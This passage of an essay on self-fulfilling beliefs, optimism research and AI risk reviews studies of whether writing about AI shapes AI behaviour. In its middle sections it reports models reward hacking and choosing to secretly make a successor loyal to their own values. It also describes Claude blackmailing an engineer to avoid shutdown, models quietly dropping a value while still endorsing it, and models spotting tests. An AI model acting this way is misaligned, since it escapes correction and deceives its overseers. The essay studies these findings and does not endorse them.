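Other plans do change the chance of success. Suppose one group spends its money preparing for a world with steerable superintelligence, which raises the value of success from 80 to 100 and leaves its chance at 40%. That plan has an expected value of 40. A second group spends the same amount on the steering problem, which raises the chance to 55% and leaves the value at 80, so its plan has an expected value of 44. Someone who assumed success and looked only at what followed would wrongly pick the first plan. Drexler says people must seek steerable AI as well as assume it, so he would not want them to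 neglect the second plan. But to see that the second plan is better, they have to estimate how each plan changes the odds.

Even here they only need to compare the two chances. If these were 4% and 5.5%, the plans would be worth 4 and 4.4, and the second would still be better by the same proportion. Drexler could fairly say that arguing over whether the true figure is nearer 5% or 50% makes no difference to this choice.

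The chance of successfully steering superintelligence affects what people should do once they have an option whose value does not depend on it. Suppose success is worth 80, failure is worth 0, and holding off building superintelligence keeps a world worth 30. Going ahead is worth 44 if the chance of success is 55%, so they should build, but only 4.4 if the chance is 5.5%, so they should wait. Drexler leaves out the option of waiting by assuming that "we're on a path to superintelligence". That is a forecast about what governments and companies will do, and people who campaign to stop development are trying to make it false.

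## When confidence changes the outcome

Drexler's forecast that superintelligence is coming could help bring it about, because people who believe it have little reason to campaign for a halt. Weather forecasts, by contrast, don't affect the weather. A belief is self-fulfilling if holding it makes it more likely to be true, and self-defeating if holding it makes it less likely. Self-fulfilling beliefs provide the best argument for choosing what to believe, because someone who adopts one may end up both better off and right.

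### The shipowner and the climber

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knew that the ship was old and poorly built and had often needed repairs. He had doubts about it, but a refit would be expensive. He persuaded himself that the ship had survived so many voyages and storms that it would surely survive one more, and that he could trust in Providence. By the time it sailed, he sincerely believed that it was safe. It sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

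Clifford held the owner responsible for the deaths because the owner had stifled his doubts instead of investigating them, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had happened to arrive. Clifford concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

The American philosopher William James thought this rule too strict. In an essay he reprinted in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897), he described a climber who can get off a mountain only by making a dangerous leap. Confidence steadies her legs, but if she doubts herself, she hesitates until she is tired and trembling, jumps in despair and falls. She has no proof beforehand that she can clear the gap, and waiting for it would make her less likely to succeed.

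The climber's confidence improves her jump, but the shipowner's confidence doesn't strengthen the hull and stops him from repairing it. The climber also risks only her own life, while the shipowner risks the lives of passengers who have no say.

### What James required

In the title essay of the collection, James said that our hopes may decide a question only if four conditions hold. The option must be living, which means that both answers are real possibilities for the person choosing. It must be forced, so that refusing to choose amounts to choosing one side. It must be momentous. *The Will to Believe*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton University, gives the example of a caller who offers a free year-long trip through Europe and Asia to anyone who says yes on the spot. Finally, the intellect must be unable to settle the question.

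Clifford's shipowner fails the last condition because he could have had the ship inspected to find out whether it was sound, so James could condemn him too. The climber meets the condition because she can't test the leap without making it, and staying on the ledge is itself a decision.

A person's estimate of AI risk meets some of these conditions but not all. The question is living and momentous for many people, and nobody can settle it by looking up the answer. But it isn't forced, because someone who is unsure whether AI will cause a catastrophe can say 10% or 30% instead of choosing between "it will" and "it won't". Decisions about AI often are forced, since a company either releases a system this month or doesn't, but people can make such decisions whatever their credence.

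James narrows this gap by tying belief to action. In the title essay, he measures how live a hypothesis is by a person's willingness to act on it, and says that willingness to act irrevocably is, in practice, belief. By that standard, a climber who commits herself to the leap believes in it, even if she would put her chances at 60% when asked. Cohen and Bratman would say instead that she has accepted a premise. A calibrated person can therefore do some of what James defends, by jumping wholeheartedly while keeping the 60% estimate. His argument conflicts with calibration only when the climber can't jump well without raising her estimate.

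### A model of shared confidence

Suppose a group shares confidence *c* that something will turn out well, and let *f*(*c*) be the chance that it does, given that confidence. The group's belief is accurate when *c* = *f*(*c*). The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of AI risk.

Where confidence raises effort, the chance might be

*f*(*c*) = 0.2 + 0.6*c*.

The only accurate belief is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the group talks itself into believing 0.9, people work harder and the chance rises to 0.74, but 0.9 is still an overestimate. The gain is also hard to keep. A member who works out the true chance will tell the others, and if they lower their confidence to match, they work less hard and the chance falls to about 0.64. A second correction lowers it to about 0.59, and further corrections bring it back to 0.5.

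A Brier score does not help here because it assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. The accurate group has an expected score of 0.25. A group that is certain of success has an 80% chance of succeeding, so its expected score is 0.20, which is better. But a group that is certain of failure has a 20% chance of succeeding and also has an expected score of 0.20. Both groups score better than the accurate group because their certainty makes the outcome more predictable, whether or not that outcome is good.

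The group can avoid the problem if its effort depends on its resolve and not directly on its forecast. It could then decide to work as hard as people who are 90% confident, which gives it a 74% chance, while believing that its chance is 74%. Max More wanted this attitude, which requires no false belief. The case for choosing a belief is strongest for people who can't separate their effort from their forecast and will work less as soon as they see the real odds.

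Where confidence lowers precaution, the chance might be

*f*(*c*) = 0.9 − 0.5*c*.

The accurate belief is now 60%. A group that is 95% confident stops checking for faults, and its chance drops to about 43%. A group that is only 20% confident takes so much care that its chance is 80%. Anyone who thinks people should adopt whichever belief produces the best result must therefore recommend underconfidence here, just as they recommend overconfidence where confidence raises effort. As before, a group can avoid the error by separating action from belief. It can take every precaution that a frightened group would take and, as long as it keeps doing so, believe that its chance is 80%.

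In some situations, a good outcome depends on enough people expecting it. Suppose its chance is 0.1 when shared confidence is below 0.5, and 0.8 otherwise. A group that believes 0.1 and a group that believes 0.8 are then both calibrated, because each belief brings about the chance it states. Calibration therefore gives no reason to prefer either belief. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the first group and 0.16 for the second, even though the good outcome is less likely in the first.

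The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, illustrated it with a bank run. A sound bank survives if its depositors stay confident, but fails if enough of them expect it to fail and withdraw their money. In an earlier example from James, a few robbers loot a train full of brave passengers. The robbers can count on one another, while each passenger fears being shot before anyone else resists. If each passenger expected the others to resist too, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

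This is the best argument for choosing a belief, but it only supports a group choosing together. A single passenger who decides that everyone will rise is wrong and will probably be shot. A depositor who leaves her savings in a failing bank out of optimism loses them. Groups usually move from the bad outcome to the good one when somebody changes the facts. For example, a government that insures deposits gives savers evidence that their money is safe, so they don't have to take it on faith.

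### Which case AI resembles

Whether a researcher's confidence changes the outcome depends on what she is confident about. Her confidence that AI will go well for humanity has almost no effect on whether it does. If the chance were 0.6 plus a ten-thousandth of her confidence, the accurate belief would be 0.60006, so she can estimate humanity's odds much as she would forecast the weather. Her own project is more like the leap, because if she expects to fail, she may give up on an idea that needed another month. But once she has a result, she has to check whether it is correct, because confidence won't fix a flaw in her proof.

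A laboratory faces both situations at once. Its engineers need to believe that a problem can be solved, or at least work as if it can, but its managers must not assume that the engineers have already solved it. The first kind of confidence keeps people looking for a way to make a system safe, while the second led Clifford's shipowner to send out an unsafe ship. A cheerful company culture is likely to encourage both. Managers can't appeal to James's argument when they decide whether to release a system, because they can order more tests and most of the people at risk are outside the company.

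A whole society resembles the train in some ways. If every AI company expects the others to race ahead, each has a reason to race, and their expectations come true. If each expected the others to hold back, more of them might do so. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a list on LessWrong, suggests that *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, may have encouraged a race between countries by predicting one. It also links to a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of general AI, by getting people interested in it. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped create the danger, though through that interest rather than by making anyone despair.

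The same list includes a quote from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the belief in inevitable doom is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". This is plausible for people who conclude that nothing can help, but it doesn't apply to everyone with a high p(doom). Yudkowsky has one of the highest, and he responded by campaigning to stop companies from building superintelligence. If the campaign worked, his belief would have helped prevent the outcome he predicted.

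Public confidence can also reduce precaution. Voters who expect AI to turn out well have less reason to demand testing or regulation, and governments may spend less on both. Nobody has measured whether this outweighs the extra effort that hope produces, so the argument that optimism is self-fulfilling does not show that society should be more optimistic. If the loss of precaution is the larger effect, the same argument supports more fear. Where mutual suspicion is the problem, as in a race, companies and governments could agree to limits that each can verify. This would give them good reason to trust one another, as deposit insurance gives depositors good reason to trust their banks.

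### Hyperstition

A hyperstition is a fiction that helps make itself real. The philosopher Nick Land coined the word in 1995 from "hyper" and "superstition", while he belonged to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of experimental theorists at Warwick University. People have since applied the word to Bitcoin, which has value because enough buyers expect others to want it.

The idea is broader than a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the story doesn't have to begin as a prediction, and nobody has to believe it at first. A novelist might invent a machine to entertain readers, and an engineer who grew up on the book might later build it. Land and his colleagues also developed accelerationist philosophy, and later accelerationists took up the idea that a movement can bring about the future it describes.

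When a story comes true, it is usually because people read it and acted on it. Stories can also come true through language models. A model's training text includes a lot of writing about AI, so the model learns how machines behave partly from stories about treacherous ones. Researchers can test this effect by changing the training text and measuring what the model does.

### Testing whether stories about AI shape AI

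Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that training a model to predict essays about powerful AI having bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale, and then a large company to try the best ones. He did not present the effect as established, and later told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

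Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In an early experiment, Anthropic researchers trained one version of their model Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often does this, and another on invented documents saying that it never does. According to AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the first version cheated more, but the difference shrank sharply after any later training that addressed the model's behaviour.

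A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, and its developers then teach it to behave as a helpful assistant in post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test that trained models from scratch. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

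The models differed in their training data about AI. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents that discuss AI, about 9% of the total. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents written by other AI systems. In one set of these documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation does something harmful, and in the other it considers the harmful option and rejects it.

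The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. A language model wrote this scenario from a passage in *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI catastrophe by the AI Futures Project. Articles were the source for 2,671 of the scenarios, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread.

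The figures below show how often each model chose the misaligned action. After post-training, the researchers also told each model to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| What the model read about AI | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
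| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data improved the models' choices, which supports Turner's worry about ordinary web text. Adding documents about well-behaved AI helped far more. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a weaker effect, raising the rate of misaligned choices by six points on the article questions and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on those documents did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

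Timing made a difference. When the researchers added the harmful documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the rate on the article questions rose to 74%, and it was still 43% after post-training. Adding documents about aligned AI at the same point cut the rate to about 1%, which rose to 9% after post-training. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without retraining a model from scratch.

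The results have limits. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and the researchers had the resources to train each model only once. They also produced about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question. General fiction with likeable AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model of similar size that predates the synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time on the article questions and 4% on the textbook ones. Its training differed throughout, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but it shows that a model can score this well without the synthetic documents.

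### What survives later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a much more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of the documents about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

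On the multiple-choice questions written by Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. That order did not hold in more realistic conversations. Both copies trained on text about AI behaviour did at least as well as the third, and on most tests it made no difference whether the behaviour described was good or bad. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on text about misaligned AI did best. When the copies worked as agents on tasks with an incentive to cheat or deceive, their average results were about the same.

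OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model without teaching it whether to behave in an aligned way. If so, a frightening essay about AI might help as much as a reassuring one. They also say such documents might make models better at detecting tests, which would improve their scores without improving their behavior elsewhere.

Anthropic got more encouraging results. Its researchers had found that Claude and other models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. According to The Next Web (2026), they believed the source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the story was not named Claude. They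 took this as a sign that the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when it is not playing the character it learned in safety training.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the statement of values that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI. The stories did not mention blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the advantage of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence that benign documents can help, but weaker evidence that evil robots in fiction caused the blackmail, because the researchers added new stories and did not remove the old ones. Misbehaviour on a set of similar tests fell close to zero after ordinary training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user facing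 an ethical dilemma.

Differences in later training may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the documents' effect, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and did not target alignment. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents can determine what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different statements of how they should behave.

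Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when later training works against earlier training. They used models with up to 110 billion parameters and an invented job assigning crews to trading voyages. One model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair charter. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which motive was correct. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the process with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheaper crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

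After the model began choosing on price, it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would miss the change, which matters for the hope that AI will live up to the stories it reads. Baines and colleagues also found that models often failed to follow rules they had read about but never practised. The job is artificial and simpler than real work, and AI companies may have better methods than the published ones. But commercial training rewards success at many kinds of tasks, and some of those rewards probably conflict with the values in the documents.

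Text about AI can therefore change how AI behaves, most reliably on questions closely related to the text and when later training is consistent with it. Nobody has shown that existing gloomy writing about AI makes the most capable models dangerous.

### Choosing the data without changing the estimate

A developer who accepts these results has a reason to include documents about well-behaved AI in the training data. The results don't give her a reason to think AI is safer than the evidence suggests, because a model learns from its training data and not from her private opinion. She could put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and still approve a million stories about trustworthy machines. If she lowered her estimate to 5% without changing the data, the model would be the same.

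Suppose she puts the risk at 20%, then concludes from experiments that better documents would reduce it to 18%. Once she has used those documents, she should lower her estimate to 18%. Her estimate is more hopeful because she changed the system and had evidence that the change would work. In the same way, the shipowner could have justified his confidence by paying for the refit.

The question of whether people should write less about dangerous AI came up in the first comment on Turner's essay. The commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, asked Turner to add a prominent note saying that developers should intervene in the AIs and leave human discussion alone. He expected some people to use the idea as an easy way to blame those who warn about AI. Turner at first thought this too defensive and said that the harm from public discussion was an empirical question. He then added a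 note saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of other tokens.

The numbers support him. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of each kind of document during the main part of pretraining, roughly the length of 40,000 novels, while an essayist who keeps quiet keeps only a few thousand tokens out of the training data. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about its own scenarios and adds that companies can filter their data if the effect proves serious. It compares relying on public silence to getting into a self-driving car that takes its destination from everything humans have written, and then begging people never to mention Death Valley. Website owners who are still worried can ask AI companies' data-collection programs to skip their pages, as one reader of Turner's post suggested.

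Filtering also has a drawback. Another reader wanted to use moderately advanced AI to help align far more advanced AI, and did not see how it could do so without knowing how alignment fails. The results from Tice and colleagues ease this worry, since the documents that worked best describe the harmful option and show the AI rejecting it. Developers can add such examples without removing the warnings.

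A third reader asked when it would have been a mistake to write about misaligned AI. If ordinary human text can't make an AI dangerous, the writing did no harm. If ordinary text can make an AI dangerous even without mentioning bad AI, people need to discuss the danger in order to avoid it. The writing is a mistake only if human text is safe apart from the passages about misaligned AI, and avoiding such passages stopped being possible long ago, when *2001: A Space Odyssey* introduced HAL 9000. The argument supports discussing the subject, but it is a weaker defense of any particular essay, since one more careless essay could still do slight harm and teach nobody anything. Turner thinks a lot of speculation about doom is misleading and the world would be better without it, but he treats this as a separate complaint, which would apply even if no AI read the speculation.

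## The evidence on whether optimists do better

Most of the evidence that Max More gave for dynamic optimism compares people who already differed in outlook. Developers can test whether a set of documents changes a model by training two copies that differ only in those documents, but psychologists can't copy people. In the 1997 essay that Fabulich reposted to the list, More promised "sound scientific evidence that optimism really does promote success and health" before he discussed the twelve characteristics in detail. Much of that evidence came from the psychologist Martin Seligman, who described his research in *Learned Optimism* (Seligman, 2011), first published in 1991.

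### What the insurance company measured

Seligman studied explanatory style, a person's habitual way of explaining why things happen to them. His questionnaire describes twelve events, six bad and six good, such as going on a bad date or suddenly becoming rich. People imagine experiencing each event and write down its most likely cause. They rate from 1 to 7 how much the cause lies in themselves or elsewhere, how likely it is to last, and how much it affects other areas of their lives. An optimist in this sense might blame a bad date on a tiring week but attribute a good one to being a charming person.

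Metropolitan Life, a large American insurer, hired about 5,000 sales agents a year, and half of them quit within twelve months. Seligman first tested 200 experienced agents and found that the more optimistic half had sold 37% more in their first two years. But selling well could have made them optimistic, so he next tested 104 agents when the company hired them in January 1983. Within a year 59 had quit, and the less optimistic half were twice as likely to do so. The more optimistic half also sold 20% more.

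More relied chiefly on a larger study that began in 1985, when 15,000 applicants took both Seligman's questionnaire and the industry's usual aptitude test. Met Life hired 1,000 people who had passed the aptitude test, regardless of their optimism. It also hired 129 who had failed it but scored in the top half for optimism, whom Seligman called the special force. The table shows how much more each optimistic group sold than the pessimists among the regular hires.

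| Group | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists among the regular hires | 8% | 31% |
| Special force | 21% | 57% |

More gave these figures correctly but left out that the special force's members had only narrowly failed the test. They had scored 9 to 11, and the pass mark was 12, which only 30% of applicants reached. Their success therefore does not show that optimism can make up for a serious lack of aptitude.

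The percentages imply that the special force outsold the regular optimists by about 12% in the first year and 20% in the second. Seligman told Annenberg Learner that the group "outsold everyone", but wrote in his book only that it sold at least as much as the regular optimists. Optimism can't easily explain this gap, because both groups had scored high on it and the special force sold more despite its lower aptitude scores. A few exceptional agents among the 129 might account for it, and Seligman gives no margins of error.

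### Why the sales figures don't show that adopting optimism helps

To decide whom to hire, Met Life only needed a test that predicted sales, but More's readers wanted to know whether becoming more optimistic would help them do better. The study doesn't show whether it would, because nobody randomly assigned agents an outlook. Agents who arrived with good health, savings and many friends may have been both more optimistic and better placed to sell insurance. The agents took the test at the start, so their sales at Met Life couldn't have made them optimistic, but earlier successes might have.

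Seligman expected persistence to matter more as refusals accumulated, and the widening gap in the second year fits his theory. Any other advantage that grows with time, such as a longer list of satisfied clients, could also explain it.

A better test would train randomly chosen agents to explain failure more optimistically and compare their sales with everyone else's. Schulman (1999), in *Applying Learned Optimism to Increase Sales Productivity*, recommends such training to companies, but the three trials he cites for its benefits were about preventing depression and anxiety. He also reports, from unpublished pilot research, that optimists outsold pessimists by 20% to 40% in several other industries. Schulman managed research in Seligman's laboratory and was president of a consulting firm that offered optimism testing, which is a good reason to want independent confirmation of these figures.

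Explanatory style also differs from a forecast. Schulman imagines an agent who makes 20 calls and gets 20 refusals. According to Seligman, about one call in ten leads to an appointment, so even a competent agent will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time (0.9^20). An agent who concludes that she is hopeless has overreacted to weak evidence, and one who thinks "that can happen to the best of them" is closer to the truth. Part of what the questionnaire counts as optimism may therefore be accuracy. But the questionnaire would also give a high score to an agent who blamed the customer for every lost sale, however many he lost.

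Seligman checked whether Met Life applicants could fake their answers. He told some people to appear as optimistic as they could and offered $100 for the best score, but they scored no higher than anyone else. This suggests that people can't adopt an optimistic explanatory style just by deciding to, though months of practice might change it.

More's other examples have the same weakness as the sales figures. He cited optimistic students who got better grades, optimistic cadets who stayed at West Point, and optimistic basketball teams that improved the following season. He also reported that the more pessimistic presidential nominee lost nine of the ten American elections from 1948 to 1984, even after allowing for the polls. Candidates don't take questionnaires, so Zullow, Oettingen and colleagues scored the explanations that public figures gave in their own words (*Pessimistic Explanatory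 Style in the Historical Record*, 1988). Ten elections is a very small sample, and a candidate whose party has governed through good years has more reason to be cheerful.

### Optimism and health

More made his boldest claim about health, writing that optimism can "save our lives". He cited a British study that followed 69 women with breast cancer for five years. The women who fought the disease optimistically were more likely to survive than those who responded with passive fatalism.

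Steven Greer, who led that study, later worked on a much larger one (Watson and colleagues, 1999), which followed 578 women with early breast cancer and found that a fighting spirit did not improve their survival. Women who felt very helpless were more likely to relapse or die within five years, which gives some support to what More said about passivity. Coyne and colleagues (2007) studied 1,093 patients with head and neck cancer and found that emotional well-being did not predict how long they lived. Well-being isn't the same as optimism, but this result counts against More's argument that feelings affect cancer through the immune system.

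The evidence on heart disease is more favourable. Rozanski and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies of 229,391 people and found that optimists had a 35% lower risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and a 14% lower risk of dying from any cause during the studies. These studies only observed people, so illness may have made some of them pessimistic. Optimists may also look after themselves better, as More suggested, citing a study in which pessimistic Harvard graduates were less likely to give up smoking. If habits explain the difference, optimism would do little to protect someone who keeps smoking.

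### Experiments that raise expectations

To find out whether optimism causes success, researchers have to change people's expectations and keep everything else the same. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, did this with 203 people who took a practice maths test. They told a randomly chosen group that they would probably get 70% of the real test right, and told the rest 30%. Another 51 people, who knew about the trick, predicted the results and could win money for accuracy.

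| | Told to expect 70% | Told to expect 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Score they expected | 68.4% | 46.5% |
| Score they got | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Score that observers predicted | 67.3% | 54.9% |

The feedback raised expectations by 22 percentage points and scores by about one, and the difference in scores could easily be chance. The data are consistent with a true benefit of up to about eight points, but not with the 12 that the observers predicted. Optimism also made the forecasts much worse. The hopeful group overestimated their scores by 23 points, and the other group by less than three.

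Tenney and colleagues got similar results when people guessed strangers' ages from photographs. They also repeated the maths test in person at Berkeley, where the two groups averaged 54.4% and 54.0%. In a later experiment, observers saw several facts about each person, such as age and practice score. They still gave optimism too much weight but, according to The Psychologist, judged the other clues fairly well.

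Optimism did affect how long people kept trying. The researchers gave 310 people a set of *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which the player looks for one small figure in a crowded drawing and can give up at any time. Those told they were good at it searched for 15 minutes in total, and those told they were bad at it searched for 12.4. The first group found an average of 5.6 of the 12 figures and the second found 5.3, a difference that again could be due to chance. Observers had expected the groups to find 8.1 and 6.1.

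This supports Seligman's claim that optimists persist, but not the further claim that they get much better results. Persistence may help more in sales, because each extra call reaches a new person, while a player who keeps looking may be searching the same picture again. The experiments are better evidence about cause than the insurance study, but weaker evidence about long careers, because they lasted only minutes and the largest gap at Met Life appeared in the second year.

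### The optimism that people recommend

Many people would give the same advice as More. Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008), in *Prescribed Optimism*, asked 383 people about characters facing an investment, an award application, an operation or a dinner party. One group rated how the character ought to predict the outcome, on a scale from −4 for extreme pessimism, through 0 for accuracy, to +4 for extreme optimism. Their average was 1.12, and they chose moderate optimism nearly twice as often as accuracy. A second group rated what the characters would actually predict, and a third rated what they themselves would predict. Both averaged 0.82. People apparently think that we are too optimistic to be accurate but should be even more optimistic. Armor and colleagues note that their results do not show whether this advice is wise.

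Two other teams replicated the finding, but Miller et al. (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, suspected that it depended on the word "optimistic". They gave 331 students similar stories. Half answered the original question and again favoured optimism. The others said whether the character should underestimate, accurately estimate or overestimate the chance of success, and their average answer leaned slightly towards underestimating. Across three studies with 663 students, participants recommended being, feeling and thinking optimistic, but not overestimating the odds. This matches More's distinction between an attitude and an estimate.

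People do recommend some overestimation when a character needs to work hard. In another experiment, Tenney and colleagues told 80 people a character's true chance of success and asked what the character should believe it was. Their answers averaged eight percentage points above the truth when the character needed motivation, but less than two points above it when she had to make decisions based on the number, and that smaller gap could be due to chance. The characters in Miller's stories had little control over what happened next, which may be why those students saw no use for an inflated estimate. People who recommend one trade accuracy for a gain in performance that was barely detectable in Tenney's other experiments.

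### Imagining success and imagining obstacles

Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, distinguish two kinds of positive thinking: expectations, which are judgements that something good is likely, and fantasies, which are pleasant images of it happening. They asked 83 male students in Munich how likely they were to find a suitable job, and how often they had positive and negative daydreams about starting work. Two years later they managed to question 40 of them again. Those who had rated their chances highly had received more job offers and earned more. Those whose daydreams were mostly pleasant had received fewer offers, earned less and sent out fewer applications.

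Oettingen and Mayer found the same pattern in students with a crush, students facing an exam and patients recovering from hip replacements. They suggest that people who enjoy an imagined success feel less need to work for it and don't prepare for what could go wrong. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) add that this applies at least when the goal is hard to reach. These results fit More's complaint about people who dreamed of uploading their minds and neglected their health. But they also suggest his selective focus is riskier than he thought, because he told optimists to dwell on thoughts that bring joy.

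This study doesn't show that confidence causes success either. As Oettingen and Mayer point out, expectations draw on past performance, so a student with a strong record has good reason to expect offers and is also more likely to get them. A well-founded expectation would predict success even if it had no effect on effort.

Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which a person imagines the wish coming true and then the main obstacle in the way. *Self-regulation of goal setting* (Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter, 2001) reports four experiments in which people who did this committed strongly to a goal when they thought their chances were good and weakly when they thought their chances were poor. People who thought only about the wish, or only about their present situation, committed moderately whatever their chances. Mental contrasting therefore makes effort depend on a person's estimate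 of their chances, in line with More's proposal to make effort proportional to feasibility. It can't correct that estimate, so it may strengthen someone's commitment to a hopeless project if they give it a 70% chance.

Researchers often combine mental contrasting with a plan of the form "if this obstacle comes up, I will do that". *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 24 studies of this combination, with 15,907 participants in total. On average, the combination improved results by 0.34 standard deviations, or 0.24 after a correction for missing studies with weak results. At 0.24, the average person who used the method would do better than about 60% of those who didn't.

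Even that may overstate the benefit. Two studies of online courses, which included 13,909 of the participants, found effects of only 0.09 and 0.06, both small enough to be due to chance. Those students received written instructions, and Wang and colleagues found larger effects when an experimenter worked with people directly. The method probably helps a little, and more with personal guidance, but many of the encouraging results come from studies with fewer than 100 people.

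### Separating those who decide from those who carry out

A well-known drawback of hopeful planning is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, they predicted only 48.6 days.

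In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo attributed such errors to planners' habit of working from the details of their own case and ignoring how similar projects turned out. Kahneman had done this himself while helping to write a school curriculum, which his team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A colleague then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

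In *Delusions of Success* (2003), Lovallo and Kahneman advised companies to separate the people who make decisions from those who carry them out. The first group should be realistic, while the second can often benefit from optimism. This separation could preserve the extra persistence that Tenney and colleagues measured while keeping inflated forecasts out of decisions. But managers depend on engineers to tell them when a problem will be solved, so it works only if the engineers' optimism doesn't distort the managers' decisions. Managers can correct for that optimism by comparing the engineers' past estimates with how long the work took.

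### Seligman's cost-of-failure rule

Seligman put a similar limit on his own advice. He grants that pessimists see reality more accurately, and he recommends "flexible optimism," which people use in some situations and not in others. He says they should decide by asking how bad failure would be. A sales agent should be optimistic about making one more call, because she risks only her time, but a pilot deciding whether to de-ice the plane again should not be, nor should a guest deciding whether to drive home after drinking. The sales figures More uses come from Seligman's research, but More's summary of the evidence leaves out this limit.

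Suppose a call takes $2 worth of an agent's time and an appointment is worth $100 to her. The call is worth making if it has more than a 2% chance of getting her one. An agent whose true chance is 10% loses nothing by believing it is 30%, because she would call anyway. If she decides after a bad morning that it is 1%, she stops calling and gives up an average of $8 a call.

Suppose a pilot could save $2,000 by not de-icing again, a crash would cost $500 million, and the true chance that ice would cause one is 1 in 10,000. Skipping the de-icing has an expected cost of $50,000. If the pilot believes the chance is one in a million, he puts that cost at $500 and takes off without de-icing. Unlike the agent, the pilot stands to lose more by being too optimistic than by being too pessimistic.

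People seem to follow this rule to some extent without being taught it. *Is Optimism Always Best?* (Sweeny, Carroll and Shepperd, 2006) reports that people tend to become less optimistic when an outcome is important or out of their control, and when they expect to learn the result soon. But the rule is incomplete because it accounts for the harm of failing and not the harm of holding back. A patient who may die during an operation may also die without it. Being gloomy about the surgery won't reduce her risk, and she needs an accurate estimate of the danger of each choice.

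### From sales calls to decisions about AI

A safety researcher whose experiments keep failing is in a position somewhat like the insurance agent's. Each attempt usually takes few resources, and she can try again the next day. The evidence on persistence gives her some reason to treat a failed experiment as a temporary setback, but not to expect cheerfulness alone to improve her results much.

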